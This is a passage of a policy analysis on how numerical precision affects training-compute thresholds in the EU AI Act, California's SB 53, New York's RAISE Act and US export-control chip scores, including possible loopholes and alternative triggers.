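Precision makes the hardware formula easy to misuse, because one chip has a different peak speed for each number format. Suppose a 16-bit run uses 40 percent of a chip's 16-bit peak, and a 4-bit run on the same chip is twice as fast. If the 4-bit peak is four times as high, the 4-bit run's utilisation is only 20 percent. A developer would count twice the operations the chip performed in the 4-bit run by combining the 4-bit peak with the 16-bit run's 40 percent, and half of them by using both 16-bit figures. The guidelines explain how to average the peaks of different chips but have no rule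 for a run that mixes formats on one chip.

An example in the guidelines suggests that the two methods can disagree by far more than 30 percent. For an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, the European Commission multiplies 370,000 chip-hours by the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100 and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. To reach that total under 6ND, the model would have to train on about 110 trillion tokens, three times the largest figure the guidelines give for any other language model in their list of examples. Either the utilisation was much lower than 50 percent or the chip-hours included other work.

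The Act also leaves some doubt about whether operations in integer formats count, since it refers only to floating-point operations. But it defines floating-point numbers as integers scaled by an exponent, and a block of 4-bit integers with a shared power-of-two scale factor arguably fits that description. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

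A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so the notice may be due before training begins. The developer may argue at the same time that the model will be less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission accepts forecast test scores as part of this argument, including those based on scaling analyses, so a fitted scaling law can serve as legal evidence. A developer could cite a precision penalty to argue that its 4-bit model is weaker than the operation count suggests. But the burden of proof is on the developer, and published estimates of the penalty differ too much to settle a close case.

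### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This wording makes clear that integer operations count. It does not weight operations by bit width, so precision does not change the count here either. Some duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The definitions are due to be updated every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

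If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they reach a threshold ten times higher about 17 months after the lower one. Grok 4, the largest known run as of mid-2026, used about 50 times as many operations as the EU's threshold and 5 times as many as California's.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version, described in A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models distilled from these at a cost of more than $5 million. Lawmakers replaced the definition in March 2026. The new definition is the same as California's and has no cost test, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI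 Developers* (2026).

A cost test depends on precision, unlike an operation count. If a 16-bit run of just over 10^26 operations costs $140 million, a 4-bit run that is twice as fast would perform the same operations for $70 million, and New York's first version would not have covered the model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set the same two conditions, according to the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis.

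The closest federal equivalent was a 2023 executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created an export control on the weights of advanced closed models, but it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### How the United States scores exported chips

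The same bureau decides which AI chips need an export licence partly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The factor of 2 is there because data sheets count each step as two operations. If a chip supports several formats, the bureau uses the highest score.

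The main tier of controls covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP per square millimetre of chip) of at least 5.92. A lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and at 1,600 for those with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) kept the definition of TPP when it eased its policy on China and Macau in January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the bureau now considers applications case by case, subject to conditions, instead of presuming denial. As of August 2026, the regulations still require applicants to tell the bureau the total TPP of what they want to export.

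A chip that performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 40,000. If it runs 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast, the ratio NVIDIA lists for the GB200, its 4-bit score is 10,000 × 4, which is also 40,000. If it runs 4-bit arithmetic six times as fast, the ratio listed for the GB300, the score rises to 15,000 × 4, or 60,000. The faster chip scores 1.5 times as high, but by the calculation in an earlier section, it would finish a whole 4-bit training run only 12.5 percent faster.

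Extra 4-bit speed alone can therefore change a chip's legal status. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000 and qualifies for case-by-case review if its memory is slow enough. If the same chip ran 4-bit operations six times as fast as 16-bit ones, its TPP would be 24,000 and it would no longer qualify, even if the buyer trained only in 16 bits.

TPP counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. In training, the effective fraction f at 4 bits was 0.19 in the fit by Kumar and colleagues and 0.70 with the better quantizer in *QuEST*. TPP's weight is near the bottom of that range, so it probably undervalues 4-bit arithmetic for a skilled developer. Its weight of 0.5 for a 4-bit operation relative to an 8-bit one is somewhat closer to the measured value. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model was about 2.3 times less efficient per operation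 than its 8-bit counterpart, which makes a 4-bit operation worth about 0.43 of an 8-bit one.

In 2006 the bureau began to rate computers under its export rules by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, ignoring low-precision speed. According to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this removed the "inflation" that low-precision numbers had caused in the previous formula. The change suited the scientific and military computing of the time, but a modern AI chip, which does most of its work in low precision, could score very low by this measure.

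Chipmakers design around whatever the rule measures. The first AI chip controls, from October 2022, combined processing speed with the speed of connections between chips, and NVIDIA responded with versions for China that had slower connections. A year later the bureau rewrote the entry, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. The H20 kept fast memory, which TPP does not count but which matters a great deal for running trained models.

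### Is the number of operations a good trigger?

Heim and Koessler argue for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) because training computation correlates with capability, developers can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it against records of the chips used and how long they ran. Most other measures of a model are available only after training. They recommend using the threshold as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of risk that determines what safeguards a model needs.

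In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that the relation between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold to work. Better data and algorithms let small models outperform older, larger ones. Techniques applied after training, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers, improve its abilities while adding little to the operations counted toward the threshold.

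Later evidence supports the factual claims in both papers. Mertens and colleagues found that computation explained most of the performance of frontier models, which supports using it as a first filter. But Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 operations to train would take 2.8 × 10^23 two years later, far below the EU's threshold. Small reasoning models can also match much larger ones, and none of the three laws counts the computation a model uses to answer its users.

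How damaging this is depends on what a law is supposed to catch. The EU's threshold targets models that match the most advanced ones. With training runs growing fivefold a year, it would have to rise from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 operations in two years to keep pace. A threshold for a fixed dangerous ability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^23 over the same period. The two are almost a thousandfold apart, so updating a threshold for technical progress can mean raising or lowering it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjustments to reflect better algorithms and hardware but doesn't specify the direction. Article 51 refers to the state of the art, which suggests a higher threshold. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) suggest a lower one, since they warn that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic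 risks in future and may need further legislation.

Hooker's objection is weaker against the EU's system than against California's. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact warrant it, and the developer of a model above that threshold can try to rebut the presumption. Missed models and false alarms can therefore be corrected if somebody notices them. California's SB 53 has no such exceptions in its definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside the definition whatever its capabilities.

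Hooker also recommends thresholds that are updated as the field changes. These would not go out of date as a fixed number does, but a regulator would need figures for everyone's training runs to set them, and developers of closed models have largely stopped publishing theirs. Confidential notifications like the EU's could give the regulator some of the missing figures, but outside forecasters would still lack them.

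### What a precision adjustment would gain

A fair adjustment would multiply each operation by its effective fraction, so that two runs expected to reach the same loss would get the same count. With f = 0.7, a 4-bit run of 10^25 operations would count as 7 × 10^24. The present rule overstates such a run by a factor of 1.4, which is slightly more than the 30 percent error the Commission already tolerates and equals about ten weeks of progress at Ho's rate. The adjustment would mainly exempt a few 4-bit models just above the threshold from the duty to notify.

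Copying the export formula would do more harm than leaving the count unchanged. If each 4-bit operation counted as a quarter of a 16-bit one, a developer could perform 4 × 10^25 of them before reaching the EU's threshold. At f = 0.7, the resulting model would be as good as one trained with 2.8 × 10^25 operations in 16 bits. Undervaluing 4-bit arithmetic is acceptable for chips because TPP is also calculated from the chip's 16-bit speed and the higher result counts, but a training run would have no second result to correct the undercount.

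Any adjustment would also give developers a reason to dispute what "4-bit" means. Under bit weighting, NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run would count as 1.8 × 10^23 operations if the weight were based on the rounded numbers, and 7.2 × 10^23 if it were based on the 16-bit arithmetic the chip performed. Some of the model's layers also stayed in 16 bits, so an auditor would need a record of the format used in each layer at each stage of training, whereas the current rule requires only N and D.

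A rule that gave each number format a fixed weight would be easy to exploit even with perfect records. If a regulator had adopted the 4-bit value from Kumar's fit, a developer with a quantizer as good as the one in *QuEST* would get 3.7 times as much effective computation as the rule assumed. Fixed weights also can't account for when the developer uses extra bits, which affects their value, as NVIDIA's late switch to 16 bits showed. Measuring a separate weight for every training recipe would require an expensive high-precision run of each one for comparison.

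The plain count also has a loophole, since a developer close to the line can get more from each operation by using 16 bits. But avoiding a notification this way roughly doubles the running time compared with the fastest 4-bit recipes. Excluding parent models leaves a larger gap. A company can train a parent with 5 × 10^25 operations for internal use and sell a distilled model that took 5 × 10^24, and the sold model would not be presumed to have high impact. New York's first version had a trigger for this case, but the amended definition dropped it.

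### Company size and measured capability

New York also changed its test for large developers from spending on computation to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and neither number formats nor better algorithms affect it. The revenue test also spares small companies the cost of compliance. But revenue has little to do with what a model can do, and a new company that trains on investors' money may have almost none. Such a company would still have to publish a transparency report for a model above 10^26 operations, which Davis Wright Tremaine lists among the duties of all frontier developers, but it would avoid the additional duties for large ones.

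A trigger based on measured capability would be closest to the risk. It would catch efficient small models and distilled ones, and would make the argument over operations mostly unnecessary. But capability is hard to measure. METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that, under a legal limit of 24 hours, it would have been unclear whether the model exceeded the limit. A developer can also know its operation count before training a model, but can test the model only after it exists, when the company may already be using it internally.

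These weaknesses are a reason to use operation counts to decide which models a developer must test, and to base the next steps on the test results. The EU's rules come closest to this, although Article 51 leaves the choice of tests to later legislation. Numerical precision would matter more in such tests than in the operation count. Zhou and colleagues found that rounding a finished model to 4 bits hurts reasoning more than memory, so a developer that submitted a 4-bit version for testing could get a lower score than the 16-bit version it keeps for itself. A rule based on test results would therefore have to specify the number format of the tested model.
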